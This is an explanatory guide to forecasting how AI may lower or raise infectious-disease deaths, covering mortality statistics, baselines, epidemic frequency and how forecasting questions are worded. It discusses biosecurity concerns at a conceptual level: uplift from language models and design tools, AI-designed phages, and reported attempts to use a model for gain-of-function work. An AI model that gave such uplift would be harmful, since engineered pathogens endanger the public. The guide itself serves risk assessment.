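# AI, biotechnology and infectious-disease deaths: how to forecast the benefits and the risks together

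## How AI could lower or raise deaths from infectious disease

Artificial intelligence can reduce deaths from infectious disease by helping scientists find drugs and vaccines sooner and helping health authorities respond to epidemics. It can also increase them by making it easier to create or modify a dangerous pathogen, and one epidemic that began that way could kill more people than years of better medicine had saved. A forecast of the overall effect has to include both, which is difficult because the benefits mostly arrive gradually and the harm, if it comes, probably comes all at once.

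Some infectious diseases kill at a fairly steady rate. Public Health Ontario's *Tell Me More* (2022) defines an endemic disease as one that is consistently present in a region or population, at a stable level and with fairly predictable spread. Malaria is endemic in much of tropical Africa but not in Britain, where doctors see a few cases a year that lead to no sustained spread. Endemic diseases are not necessarily mild, and some kill a great many people every year. According to *Endemic vs Outbreak vs Epidemic vs Pandemic*, a glossary from NCCID, a Canadian infectious-disease centre, a rise in cases above the normal level is an outbreak if it stays within a limited place such as a school, an epidemic if it covers a larger area such as a country, and a pandemic if it crosses borders, in which case it may reach the whole world.

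Epidemics can begin naturally, or people can cause them through a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) notes that natural outbreaks happen all the time, while deliberate and accidental ones have been rare but could be catastrophic. Forecasters usually count a human-caused epidemic only if it kills at least 100,000 people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" mainly to mean stopping deliberate or unauthorised acts, and "biosafety" to mean preventing accidents in legitimate research.

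### Language models and biological design tools

A large language model (LLM) is a general AI system that learns from text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can answer questions, write code and plan a piece of work, and it can carry out some of the steps when developers connect it to other software. A biological design tool is a narrower system that learns from biological data, such as protein structures or genetic sequences, and predicts or proposes proteins, genomes or other molecules. AlphaFold, the best-known predictive model, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Other tools propose proteins that do not exist in nature. Genome language models predict or propose DNA sequences. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article on the website of the international vaccine alliance Gavi, compares the way they learn patterns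 in genetic code to the way an LLM learns patterns in sentences.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" and distinguishes two kinds of danger. LLMs may let more people do what only specialists could do before, while design tools may let the most skilled groups cause worse harm than anyone could before. In a forecast, the first mainly affects the probability that somebody succeeds in causing an epidemic, and the second mainly affects how many people die if somebody does. Sandbrink was writing when GPT-4 was new and called the risks largely speculative, so the distinction is more useful for organizing a forecaster's questions than as evidence for answering them.

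The distinction between the two kinds of system has also become less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review of general-purpose AI, describes LLM-based agents that operate specialised biological software for users, so less skilled people can use it through ordinary conversation. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude, on its own, designed new binding proteins that worked in laboratory tests.

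LLMs and biological tools still differ in who makes them. A few companies make the leading LLMs and can watch how customers use them. Biological tools come from all over the world. One inventory that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 of them across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. A forecaster who follows only the big AI companies will miss many of the beneficial and harmful developments in biology.

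### The two causal paths

AI usually helps reduce deaths by first helping a researcher find or invent a molecule that might work as a drug or as part of a vaccine. Laboratories then make and test it, companies run trials in people, regulators approve it, factories produce it, and health services get it to patients. AI has already helped with the early steps. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Chan and colleagues, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Vaccine researchers told the National Academies committee that AI had made their design work faster, but that large-scale laboratory testing remained essential. Many AI-generated designs fail, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, but testing them is so much quicker than producing candidates by hand that research still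 saves time overall. How many lives this saves depends on the later steps. If design takes one year of a ten-year project and AI halves the design time, the drug arrives only six months sooner, though that could still prevent deaths. AI could save more lives if it yields drugs that nobody would otherwise have found, or if it also speeds up the later steps.

AI could raise deaths by making an attacker more capable or by making a risky experiment easier to attempt in a legitimate laboratory. Somebody would then have to turn the idea into a real pathogen, the pathogen would have to get out by intent or accident, and it would have to spread faster than health authorities could contain it. An attempt can fail at any of these points. Harvard's Belfer Center regards lower barriers as the most immediate misuse risk, while Chan and colleagues find that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks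 and that practical laboratory skill remains a substantial obstacle. The laboratory route is less familiar than the terrorist one but just as real. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a dangerous virus in order to study it. Anthropic did not read the cases as a sign of imminent attack, and it stressed how hard it is to establish what such users intend. Intent matters less when counting deaths, because a virus that leaks from a well-meaning laboratory can kill as many people as one released on purpose.

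In a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, which Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. The survey result doesn't show how large they think the increase is. A respondent who thinks AI has raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million could give the same answer as one who thinks it has raised the risk from 1% to 5%, but those increases imply very different numbers of deaths.

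### Why the same knowledge serves both

Biologists call knowledge or equipment "dual-use" when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A Google DeepMind researcher said in an interview that information used to make a vaccine can also help to create a bioweapon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*. The overlap is hard to avoid because a scientist designing a vaccine that will still work next year needs to know how a virus might change to evade immunity, and someone who wanted the vaccine to fail would want to know the same thing. The National Academies committee adds that basic research advances in small increments, so it is very difficult to decide beforehand which pieces of information to protect.

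Recent work on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, shows both the possible benefits and the risks of AI. Researchers used genome language models to design complete phage genomes, and Chan and colleagues report that the experiments yielded 16 working viruses. Phages might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Engineers writing for Gavi see this as good reason to continue the research, but they also ask whether safeguards are developing fast enough. These phages do not infect people, and the developers of Evo 2, one of the models used, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI has designed a new human pathogen that experiments then confirmed.

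Forecasters should date any statement about what AI cannot do in biology, because it may soon be out of date. In 2025 the National Academies committee concluded that the tools then available could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. By February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was describing a case in which one had, though the virus was a phage, which infects bacteria. Much of the committee's reasoning about human pathogens may still hold, in particular its point that scientists lack good data linking viral sequences to how viruses behave in people.

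Dual use also means that AI's potential to prevent deaths and its potential to cause them are linked. An advance that makes models better at biology tends to increase both. Restricting access to a tool may prevent some misuse but also delay some medicines. The benefits can also reduce the harms directly, since faster detection and faster vaccine development would lower the death toll of any epidemic, whatever its cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this use of AI as probably a key form of protection. Estimating lives saved and lives lost separately and then subtracting would therefore miss these links.

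### Median, mean and rare disasters

An example with invented numbers shows why these forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose AI has a 99% chance of preventing 100 deaths in a country over some period, and a 1% chance of causing 20,000 deaths.

| Outcome | Probability | Change in deaths | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better medicine, no disaster | 99% | −100 | −99 |
| Disaster | 1% | +20,000 | +200 |
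| Total | 100% | | +101 |

In this example, there is a 99% chance that AI leads to 100 fewer deaths and a 1% chance that it leads to 20,000 more. The median, or middle outcome, is therefore 100 fewer deaths, but the mean, or probability-weighted average, is 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × 20,000 = 101 more deaths. The median is useful for describing what is likely to happen. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on preventing disasters needs the mean, or preferably the whole table.

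A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are rare but account for much of the expected total. The table simplifies this to a single disaster of known size, whereas real epidemics range from a handful of deaths to the tens of millions in the 1918 influenza pandemic. With a heavy tail, the mean depends on the numbers that are hardest to estimate. If the chance of disaster is 0.5% instead of 1%, the mean falls from 101 more deaths to almost exactly zero. If the chance stays at 1% but the disaster kills 200,000, the mean rises to about 1,900 more deaths. The median is 100 fewer deaths in every case. The risk may also take a long time to appear in the data. If the country faced the same odds independently each year, it would have about an 82% chance of going twenty years without a disaster and recording only benefits.

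Forecasters often break a small probability into parts. One part may be a conditional forecast, which is a probability given that some stated event or capability has occurred. Suppose the disaster in the table can happen only if AI acquires a certain capability. If that capability has a 10% chance of appearing, and the chance of disaster is 10% once it does, multiplying the two gives the original 1%. Quoting the conditional forecast of 10% without its condition overstates the risk tenfold. Breaking the probability down helps forecasters know what to watch for. If the capability does appear, the mean rises to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20,000, or 1,910 more deaths, before anyone has fallen ill.

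### The question and the order of work

The question of whether AI will reduce deaths from infectious disease is too vague to forecast unless it specifies the causes of death, the place, the end date and the comparison. For example, a forecaster could estimate how many more or fewer people worldwide will die of infectious disease from 2027 to 2036 than would have died if AI had stayed as it was at the end of 2026.

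A forecast of infectious-disease deaths can change with the causes, place and end date it covers. The toll of COVID-19 ranges from about 7 million deaths to several times that, depending on which deaths one counts. A new malaria drug would save many lives in Nigeria and hardly any in Norway, while a pandemic could reach both. Medicines take years to reach patients, so a three-year forecast will include few of the benefits of today's research, though an epidemic could occur in that time.

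When people forecast AI's effect on deaths, they most often leave out the comparison with what would have happened without the AI contribution being assessed. Deaths in 2036 might be well below today's only because vaccination and sanitation had improved, while AI might have contributed nothing or even made matters worse. The AI contribution also needs defining. Scientists already use AlphaFold every day, so a world in which AI stopped advancing in 2026 is very different from one in which nobody had ever applied AI to biology.

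With the question fixed, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose the statistic, including which deaths count and who counts them.
2. Build a baseline, which is the forecast before adding any effect of AI.
3. Estimate how many deaths from existing diseases AI-assisted drugs and vaccines will avert by the end date, allowing for failed trials and for patients whom a new medicine never reaches.
4. Estimate how much sooner AI would bring tests, treatments and vaccines in a new epidemic, and how many lives that time is worth.
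5. Judge the uplift that AI gives to people doing dangerous biology, meaning the improvement in their performance compared with similar people who lack it.
6. Turn that judgement into a yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic, with and without AI, and attach a range of death tolls.
7. Combine the benefits and the harms in one distribution, keeping track of the ways in which they depend on each other, and report both the median and the mean.
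8. Write down in advance which findings would change the forecast, then check for them and revise.

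## Choosing which deaths to forecast and how they are counted

A forecaster can work with registered deaths, modelled estimates for all causes of death, estimates for a single disease, or excess mortality. The choice can change the total severalfold. Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, but the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *World health statistics 2026* that the pandemic led to 22.1 million excess deaths in those years, about three times as many.

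### Registered deaths

In a country with a good registration system, a doctor certifies the underlying cause of each death and officials code it using the International Classification of Diseases. These records are the closest thing to a direct count, but most of the world's deaths are not recorded this way. About 61 million people died in 2023. WHO received a cause for about 21 million of them, a detailed code for about 15 million, and a meaningful code for only about 12 million. These figures are partly projections, because WHO extrapolated from older data to allow for countries that report late.

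A code such as "respiratory failure" is of little use because it describes how somebody died but not why. WHO also treats septicaemia, or blood poisoning, as an ill-defined cause. A forecaster can therefore know that an infection caused a death without knowing which disease to assign it to.

The gaps are widest in poor countries. Between 2019 and 2023, 91% of high-income countries sent WHO cause-of-death data, compared with 8% of low-income countries. In WHO's African Region, which has by far the highest malaria rates, only one of the 47 countries has high-quality data. A malaria drug could save many lives there while hardly changing the number of registered malaria deaths. That number could even rise while actual deaths fell, if a country began registering deaths it used to miss.

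The records also arrive late. At the end of 2025, only 18% of countries had reported their deaths for 2024. Another 17% were one to two years behind, 16% were more than five years behind, and 32% had never reported causes of death to WHO.

Health ministries can report deaths much faster during an epidemic. Our World in Data (2026), a website that republishes research data, was still updating WHO's series of reported COVID-19 deaths about once a month in 2026. According to the site, countries attribute deaths in different ways, so the confirmed number may not match the true number.

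### Modelled estimates

Researchers use statistical models to estimate the deaths that registers miss. The largest such project is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025), which reports the latest round, draws on 55,761 data sources, including death registers, surveys and "verbal autopsies", in which interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms.

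The collaborators first reassign deaths with vague codes to more likely underlying causes. They discard a register's data for a given place and year if it covers less than half of the deaths, or if more than half of its deaths have seriously vague codes. They then calculate each cause's share of the remaining deaths and apply that share to their estimate of all deaths in the country. For most causes, they test many statistical models on held-back data and combine the results according to how well each model predicted. They also use the combined model to estimate figures for places and years with no data.

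Counting COVID-19 deaths took an extra step because doctors had recorded some of them under other causes. The collaborators looked for causes of death that rose suddenly above their earlier trend between 2020 and 2022, and checked whether the rise followed the pattern of COVID-19 deaths. If so, they reassigned part of the rise to COVID-19. A forecast of deaths from another disease in those years could therefore be wrong because deaths were reclassified, even if it correctly predicted who fell ill.

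WHO's own global health estimates include about 61 million deaths in 2023, close to GBD's total of 60.0 million. This agreement is only weak confirmation that both are right, because WHO combines national registers with figures from UN agencies and from GBD itself.

Both sets take about two years or more to appear. GBD's figures for 2023 came out in October 2025, and WHO's for 2021 came out in 2024. Each GBD round also recalculates every year back to 1990 and replaces all earlier results. The list of causes can change too. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) dropped a category called "other pandemic-related outcomes", which the previous round had introduced, because better data made it possible to assign those outcomes to specific causes. In the tables that accompany *World Health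 Statistics 2026*, WHO warns readers not to assume that changes from earlier editions reflect real trends. A forecaster who wants to measure change between two years should take both figures from the same edition.

The estimates are also imprecise. GBD's central estimate for tuberculosis in 2023 is 1.01 million deaths, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.81 to 1.24 million. A drug that prevented 100,000 tuberculosis deaths a year would be a great success, but the improvement would fit inside that interval. Comparing two years helps somewhat, because errors that recur every year partly cancel out. Still, GBD's estimate of the fall in tuberculosis deaths between 2000 and 2023 ranges from 20% to 58%.

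Estimates for single diseases or age groups often come sooner. By March 2026, WHO and its partners had 2024 figures for HIV infections, tuberculosis and malaria cases, and deaths of children under five. These series suit a narrow question, such as the effect of one new malaria drug. Adding several together can count the same death twice, because a patient may have more than one disease. GBD counts deaths of people with both HIV and tuberculosis as HIV deaths, which takes about 210,000 deaths out of the tuberculosis total for 2023. Viral hepatitis often kills years later through liver cancer, so a forecaster also has to decide whether to count those deaths as infectious.

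Even a delay of one year can hide a major change. Alain Labrique, WHO's director of digital health, noted that the 2026 report's data stop at 2024 and so miss the effect of US cuts to foreign aid, according to Scientific American's *The world is falling short of—and even reversing—its health targets, WHO warns* (2026). WHO officials added that funding cuts also threaten data collection. Deaths could therefore rise while the statistics used to forecast them become less reliable.

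### Excess mortality

Excess mortality avoids the problem of assigning causes by including deaths of every kind:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Expected deaths are those that would have occurred without the crisis. Researchers project them from earlier years, usually 2015 to 2019 for COVID-19, as *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) explains. Expected deaths differ from a forecaster's baseline, which covers future years and has to allow for natural epidemics.

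Dividing the excess by expected deaths gives a percentage called the P-score:

P-score = 100 × (observed deaths − expected deaths) ÷ expected deaths

WHO estimates that the world had 10.4 million excess deaths in 2021, 17.9% above the expected number. This implies about 58 million expected deaths (10.4 million ÷ 0.179) and about 68.5 million observed deaths. This percentage, called the P-score, helps compare countries with different age structures. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, note that Germany and Iran had similar populations in 2019, but Germany had almost two and a half times as many deaths because its people were older. An excess of 100,000 deaths would therefore be a much larger proportional rise in Iran.

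Excess deaths include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested, and people who died of something else because hospitals were overwhelmed or because they avoided going to one. The calculation also subtracts deaths that the pandemic response prevented. Lockdowns reduced deaths from seasonal flu and road accidents, and a few countries had fewer deaths than expected, as WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) describes. WHO tries to exclude deaths from wars, disasters and other unrelated crises.

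Worldwide, the ratio of excess deaths to reported COVID-19 deaths rose from nearly two in 2020 to about ten in 2023. WHO attributes the increase in 2021 mainly to indirect deaths as health systems came under strain, and the later increase mostly to countries giving up widespread testing. The ratio averaged about three over the four years, so multiplying each year's reported deaths by three would overestimate the toll in 2020 and greatly underestimate it in 2023.

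Total deaths are easier to count than deaths by cause, but many countries cannot supply even a reliable total. For the pandemic years, WHO had sufficiently complete totals from more than 90% of high-income countries, fewer than half of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income countries. It estimated the rest with models and indirect methods. A global estimate can therefore depend heavily on one country with incomplete data. Msemburi and colleagues estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, including 4.74 million in India, where they had data for only 17 of 36 states and territories. Their uncertainty interval for India was 3.31 to 6.45 million.

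### How the expected trend changes the answer

Nobody can observe expected deaths, and reasonable methods of estimating them give different results. The simplest method averages deaths over recent years. In an ageing population, this makes expected deaths too low and excess deaths too high, because each year more people reach the ages at which death is likely. De Nicola and Kauermann (2023), in *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, therefore argue for adjusting for age.

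Death rates at a given age have also been falling in many countries, which causes an error in the opposite direction. *Excess mortality due to Covid-19* allows for population change and then compares two assumptions about death rates in 2020. Germany's deaths that year were 2.4% below expectation if death rates were expected to stay at their 2016–2019 average, but 0.9% above it if they were expected to keep falling. The same change in assumption raises Sweden's excess from 3.0% to 8.3%. Spain's was about 15% under both assumptions, so the choice of trend matters most when the excess is small.

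Small technical decisions can also change estimates substantially. WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020 and 2021. Msemburi and colleagues explain that WHO had raised the German counts for 2016 to 2018 to correct for incomplete registration, and this adjustment made deaths appear to dip in 2019. A flexible curve fitted to those counts followed the dip and produced too few expected deaths. When they used the unadjusted counts and a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000.

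Researchers also have to decide which earlier deaths count as normal. *A comprehensive analysis of all-cause and cause-specific excess deaths in 30 countries* projects expected deaths from 2011 to 2019 data. An earlier study by the same team used 2016 to 2019 and left out weeks with heatwaves or influenza outbreaks. Leaving out those weeks lowers expected deaths, so deaths from an ordinary flu season would count as excess. That may be reasonable for measuring the effect of a new virus in a year with little flu, but it would mislead anyone forecasting infectious-disease deaths as a whole.

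Revisions to estimates of excess deaths can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. In 2022, Msemburi and colleagues estimated that deaths in 2020 were 8.0% above expectation. WHO now puts the figure at 6.2%, with an interval from 4.8% to 7.6%. A question on whether the excess would reach 7% would have resolved "yes" on the earlier estimate and "no" on the later one. The estimate for 2021 hardly changed.

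### How a drug, an epidemic and disrupted care would appear

A new drug, an epidemic and the disruption that an epidemic causes to other care would leave different traces in the statistics.

| Event | Registered deaths | GBD and WHO estimates by cause | Excess mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tuberculosis drug | Fewer tuberculosis deaths, visible mainly where registration is good | A gradual fall, perhaps within the uncertainty interval | Little change at first, then a lower expected trend |
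| A new epidemic | Deaths under a new code, with some under other causes if tests are scarce | A new cause of death, which later rounds revise | A sudden rise, if the epidemic is large enough |
| Disrupted care | Small increases across many causes | Increases in several diseases, where data or models detect them | A rise that the epidemic's reported deaths do not explain |

Excess mortality is a poor way to measure the benefit of a drug. A tuberculosis drug that prevented 50,000 deaths a year would lower the world's total deaths by less than 0.1%, while the uncertainty interval for excess deaths in 2021 was 1.5 million wide. After several years of use, the drug would also have lowered the trend from which researchers calculate expected deaths, so its benefit would disappear from the excess figures even though it was still preventing as many deaths each year.

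The usual threshold for a human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths, is about 0.17% of the world's annual deaths. An epidemic of that size might be obvious in one city's weekly figures but impossible to find in a global estimate for the year. Excess mortality is the better measure when an epidemic kills millions, especially if many victims are never tested or die because hospitals cannot treat them.

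For a forecast of AI's overall effect, it makes sense to measure gradual benefits with estimates of deaths by cause, and large epidemics with excess deaths. COVID-19 deaths appear in both, so a forecaster who adds the two has to remove the epidemic's deaths from the estimates by cause first. None of these series can separate AI's contribution from everything else that affects deaths, so estimating that contribution requires other evidence.

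### Wording the question

Here is a question that looks precise but is badly specified:

> Will infectious-disease deaths fall by 10% by 2030?

The question gives no starting year, and that choice could determine the answer. A fall from 2021, when COVID-19 deaths peaked, would be almost certain, but a fall from 2025 would be much less so. The question also doesn't specify whether it means the number of deaths or the rate per head, whether liver cancer from hepatitis counts, or who supplies the figures. As a result, two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen by 2030 and still give different probabilities.

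A better question would be narrower:

> Will the central estimate of worldwide tuberculosis deaths, excluding those GBD assigns to HIV, be at least 10% lower for 2030 than for 2025 in the first GBD release to cover 2030? If no such release appears by the end of 2033, the question will be resolved on the same terms using WHO's global health estimates. If those are not available by the end of 2034, the question is void.

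Taking both years from the same release ensures that a change of method between editions isn't mistaken for a change in deaths. The question specifies a count, the central estimate to use, and how to treat people who had both HIV and tuberculosis. It also allows time for the data to arrive. A forecaster could use the same wording for a longer list of infections by naming each one. A forecast of the percentage change, with a median and a range, would give a planner more information than a yes-or-no answer.

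Even this version of the question is about a published estimate, which may differ from the true number of deaths. If a new drug worked well in countries with poor records, GBD's estimates might not show the improvement for years. A forecaster should allow for this gap, so their probability for the question may be noticeably lower than their probability that deaths will really fall by 10%.

Anyone writing a forecasting question about an epidemic has to choose between reported and excess deaths, particularly if the question sets a threshold. An epidemic with 60,000 reported deaths might have caused nearly 120,000 excess deaths if the ratio of excess to reported deaths were that of COVID-19 in 2020, or about 600,000 if it were that of 2023. Either estimate of excess deaths would pass a threshold of 100,000, but the reported deaths would not. Reported deaths settle a question within weeks, while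 excess deaths can take years. WHO planned to update *Global excess deaths associated with COVID-19 (modelled estimates)* (2021) every year and scheduled a release for 2024. In February 2025 the latest figures were still those of May 2023, which covered deaths only to the end of 2021. The totals for 2022 and 2023 appeared in the May 2026 report, so a question that depended on the 2024 release would have needed another source or a much later deadline.

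## Building a baseline before adding any effect of AI

A baseline for infectious-disease deaths combines an estimate for existing diseases with one for new epidemics. Existing diseases kill millions of people every year, and the number usually changes slowly, so recent trends are a reasonable guide. New epidemics kill few people in most years and occasionally tens of millions. Forecasting them requires estimating how often they occur and how large they become, from a record that contains very few large ones.

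### Current deaths and recent trends

The GBD study is the best starting point for a total because it covers every major infection with one set of methods, but its figures stop at 2023. The table shows estimates from *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, in millions of deaths.

| Cause | 2000 | 2023 (95% uncertainty interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 2.65 | 2.50 (2.24–2.81) | −5.5% |
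| Diarrhoeal diseases | 2.34 | 1.11 (0.81–1.54) | −53% |
| Tuberculosis, excluding people with HIV | 1.76 | 1.01 (0.81–1.24) | −43% |
| HIV | 1.49 | 0.83 (0.73–0.96) | −44% |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 0.80 (0.72–0.86) | |
| Malaria | 0.88 | 0.67 (0.26–1.26) | −24% |
| All infections | 11.62 | 8.17 | −30% |

The last row is the sum of GBD's five groups of infections, which also include measles, meningitis, typhoid and many rarer diseases. It leaves out deaths from sepsis in newborns and from liver cancer after hepatitis. By this definition, infections accounted for 23% of all deaths in 2000 and 14% in 2023. Excluding COVID-19, the total fell from 11.6 million to 7.4 million, or about 2% a year.

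The age-adjusted death rate from lower respiratory infections fell by 37.5%, but the number of deaths hardly fell because the world had more people in 2023 and more of them were old. A forecaster who extrapolates a death rate therefore has to apply it to the future population before comparing the result with a number of deaths.

Drug-resistant infection has no row of its own because these deaths already appear under pneumonia, tuberculosis and other diseases. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* estimated them from 520 million individual records and bacterial samples. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, a review of possible treatments, cites its estimates for 2021, in which resistant bacteria played a part in 4.71 million deaths and resistance itself caused 1.14 million of them. The 1.14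 million are people who would have lived if the same infection had responded to drugs. That number is the better guide to what new antibiotics could achieve, because many of the other patients would have died even if their infection had been treatable.

More recent figures exist for three diseases, including HIV. UNAIDS, the UN programme on HIV/AIDS, estimates in *Global HIV statistics* (2026) that there were 570,000 HIV deaths in 2025, with a range of 430,000 to 780,000. That is down from 600,000 in 2024 and 1.3 million in 2010. GBD's estimate for 2023 is higher than the 720,000 deaths UNAIDS estimates for 2020. Combining GBD's figure for 2023 with UNAIDS's for 2025 would show deaths falling by almost a third in two years, mostly because of the change of source.

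Tuberculosis killed about 1.13 million people in 2025, including people with HIV. This was 4% fewer than in 2024 and 35% fewer than in 2015 (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*). Malaria deaths, however, rose in 2025 (ABC News, 2026, *Malaria cases and deaths rose in 2025 as funding gaps persisted*). WHO estimates 634,000 for 2025, according to a press release on allAfrica (2026), compared with 610,000 for 2024 in its previous malaria report. Children under five made up 73% of malaria deaths.

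Together these three diseases killed 2.47 million people in 2024, according to *Fragile progress on global public health under threat*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The 2025 figures add up to 2.33 million, but more than half of that apparent fall comes from revisions. WHO and UNAIDS have since lowered their 2024 estimates for tuberculosis and HIV by a total of about 80,000 deaths. Both totals count some deaths among people with both HIV and tuberculosis twice.

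### Projections after the aid cuts

Foreign aid, which paid for much of the past decline in infectious-disease deaths, is shrinking. Development aid fell by 23% in 2025, the sharpest drop on record, and international funding for HIV fell by 18%, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). Low- and middle-income countries replaced some of the money, so their total HIV funding fell by only about 6%. Tuberculosis programmes received 30% of the annual funding target for 2027, and malaria programmes had 38% of what they needed in 2025.

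Several groups have projected how many deaths aid cuts could cause. In July 2025 UNAIDS warned of four million more AIDS-related deaths by 2029 if nobody replaced US funding (Euronews, *Millions will die in coming years if US funding for HIV programmes*, 2025). Debra ten Brink and colleagues, in a 2025 study in *The Lancet HIV*, projected between 0.8 and 2.9 million extra HIV deaths by 2030, depending on how much donors cut and how much of the loss countries could make up. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* the same year, projected 14 million extra deaths from all causes by 2030 if the US dismantled its aid agency, USAID. They based this on how death rates had varied with past USAID spending, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from other differences between countries.

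So far the estimates show nothing on that scale. HIV deaths fell in 2025, and WHO saw no clear harm to tuberculosis services in the data countries had reported, according to Shetty. This doesn't refute the projections. The UNAIDS warning assumed a complete and lasting loss of US money, which did not happen in 2025. The number of people on HIV treatment rose from 31.1 to 32.1 million, but UN Geneva (2026) reports that testing programmes shrank by 22% in high-burden settings and that use of daily preventive medicine fell by 38%. Untreated HIV usually takes about ten years to kill, so many of the deaths from infections acquired in 2025 would come in the 2030s.

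Official targets make poor forecasts. UNAIDS calculates that meeting the latest international commitments would avert 1.3 million AIDS-related deaths by 2030. But the world missed its 2025 milestones for malaria cases and deaths, and tuberculosis incidence fell by 14% between 2015 and 2025, short of the 50% target. A forecaster should give the UNAIDS scenario a low probability.

Lower vaccination could reverse other gains. Mishra reports in *Health advances marked 2025 as wars and funding cuts strained systems* that 20 million children missed essential vaccines because of conflict, supply problems and misinformation. GBD estimates that measles deaths fell from 763,000 in 2000 to 144,000 in 2023, which shows how much could be lost. The damage may take years to appear. In 2025, Mathew Kiang and colleagues modelled the United States and found that measles would probably become endemic again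 in about two decades at existing vaccination rates. They projected about 159,000 deaths over 25 years from measles, rubella, polio and diphtheria combined if childhood vaccination fell by half. Conflict is harder to project because its effect depends on wars that have not started. It probably belongs in the baseline as a wider range, or as a separate scenario.

Drug resistance is likely to increase deaths too. The study of bacterial resistance projected that by 2050 it would cause 1.9 million deaths a year, and that resistant infections would play a part in 8.2 million. A better-known forecast, from a British government review in 2016, was 10 million deaths a year. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, objected that this forecast projected unreliable current estimates decades into the future. Their criticism still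 applies, although the underlying data have improved. WHO now confirms or suspects partial resistance to the main malaria treatment in 10 African countries, up from 8 a year earlier.

Applying a constant yearly change to GBD's 7.4 million deaths in 2023, excluding COVID-19, shows how much the assumed trend matters.

| Yearly change | Deaths in 2036 | Total, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% fall, as in 2000–2023 | 5.7 million | 62 million |
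| 1% fall | 6.5 million | 68 million |
| No change | 7.4 million | 74 million |

A fall in deaths of 1% to 2% a year seems a reasonable central assumption. HIV and tuberculosis deaths were still falling by 4% to 5% a year in the latest data, but malaria deaths were rising, and the trend since 2000 includes years when aid was growing fast. COVID-19 needs its own line because the steep fall in its deaths since 2021 reflects the end of a pandemic and shouldn't be extrapolated. If it kept killing as many people a year as in 2023, it would add 8 million deaths over the ten years, though the true number will probably be lower.

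### How often large epidemics occur

The easiest way to estimate the frequency of very large epidemics is to count them. Since 1900, two have killed more than 10 million people within a few years: the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. Two events in 126 years imply a yearly chance of about 1.6%, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 5.7%. HIV has killed about 44 million people, twice WHO's estimate of excess deaths from COVID-19, but over more than four decades. Counting it as a third event raises the estimated yearly chance to 2.4%.

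Marco Marani and colleagues used a longer record, of epidemics since 1600, in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. They fitted a probability distribution to the intensities, estimated separately how many epidemics began each year, and combined the two to get the yearly chance of an epidemic above any given intensity. An epidemic as intense as COVID-19 had about a 2% chance each year, and one as intense as the 1918 influenza would now occur about once in 400 years. Because new diseases may be passing from animals to people more often, they estimated that the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic could as much as triple in the coming decades.

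Their 95% interval for the average time between epidemics like that of 1918 is 332 to 489 years, which looks too narrow. It is valid only if the model is right, and it can't fully allow for lost records or for how much the world has changed. In their own results, the yearly chance of such an epidemic varied from 0.27% to 1.9% over the four centuries.

In a 2023 paper for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, Nita Madhav and colleagues simulated the spread of many possible epidemics of influenza, coronaviruses and viral haemorrhagic fevers through a modern population. They put the yearly chance of an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%. Averaged over all the simulations, respiratory epidemics killed about 2.5 million people a year. A 2021 article from the center, using similar modelling, put the yearly chance at 2.5% to 3.3%, or 47% to 57% over 25 years.

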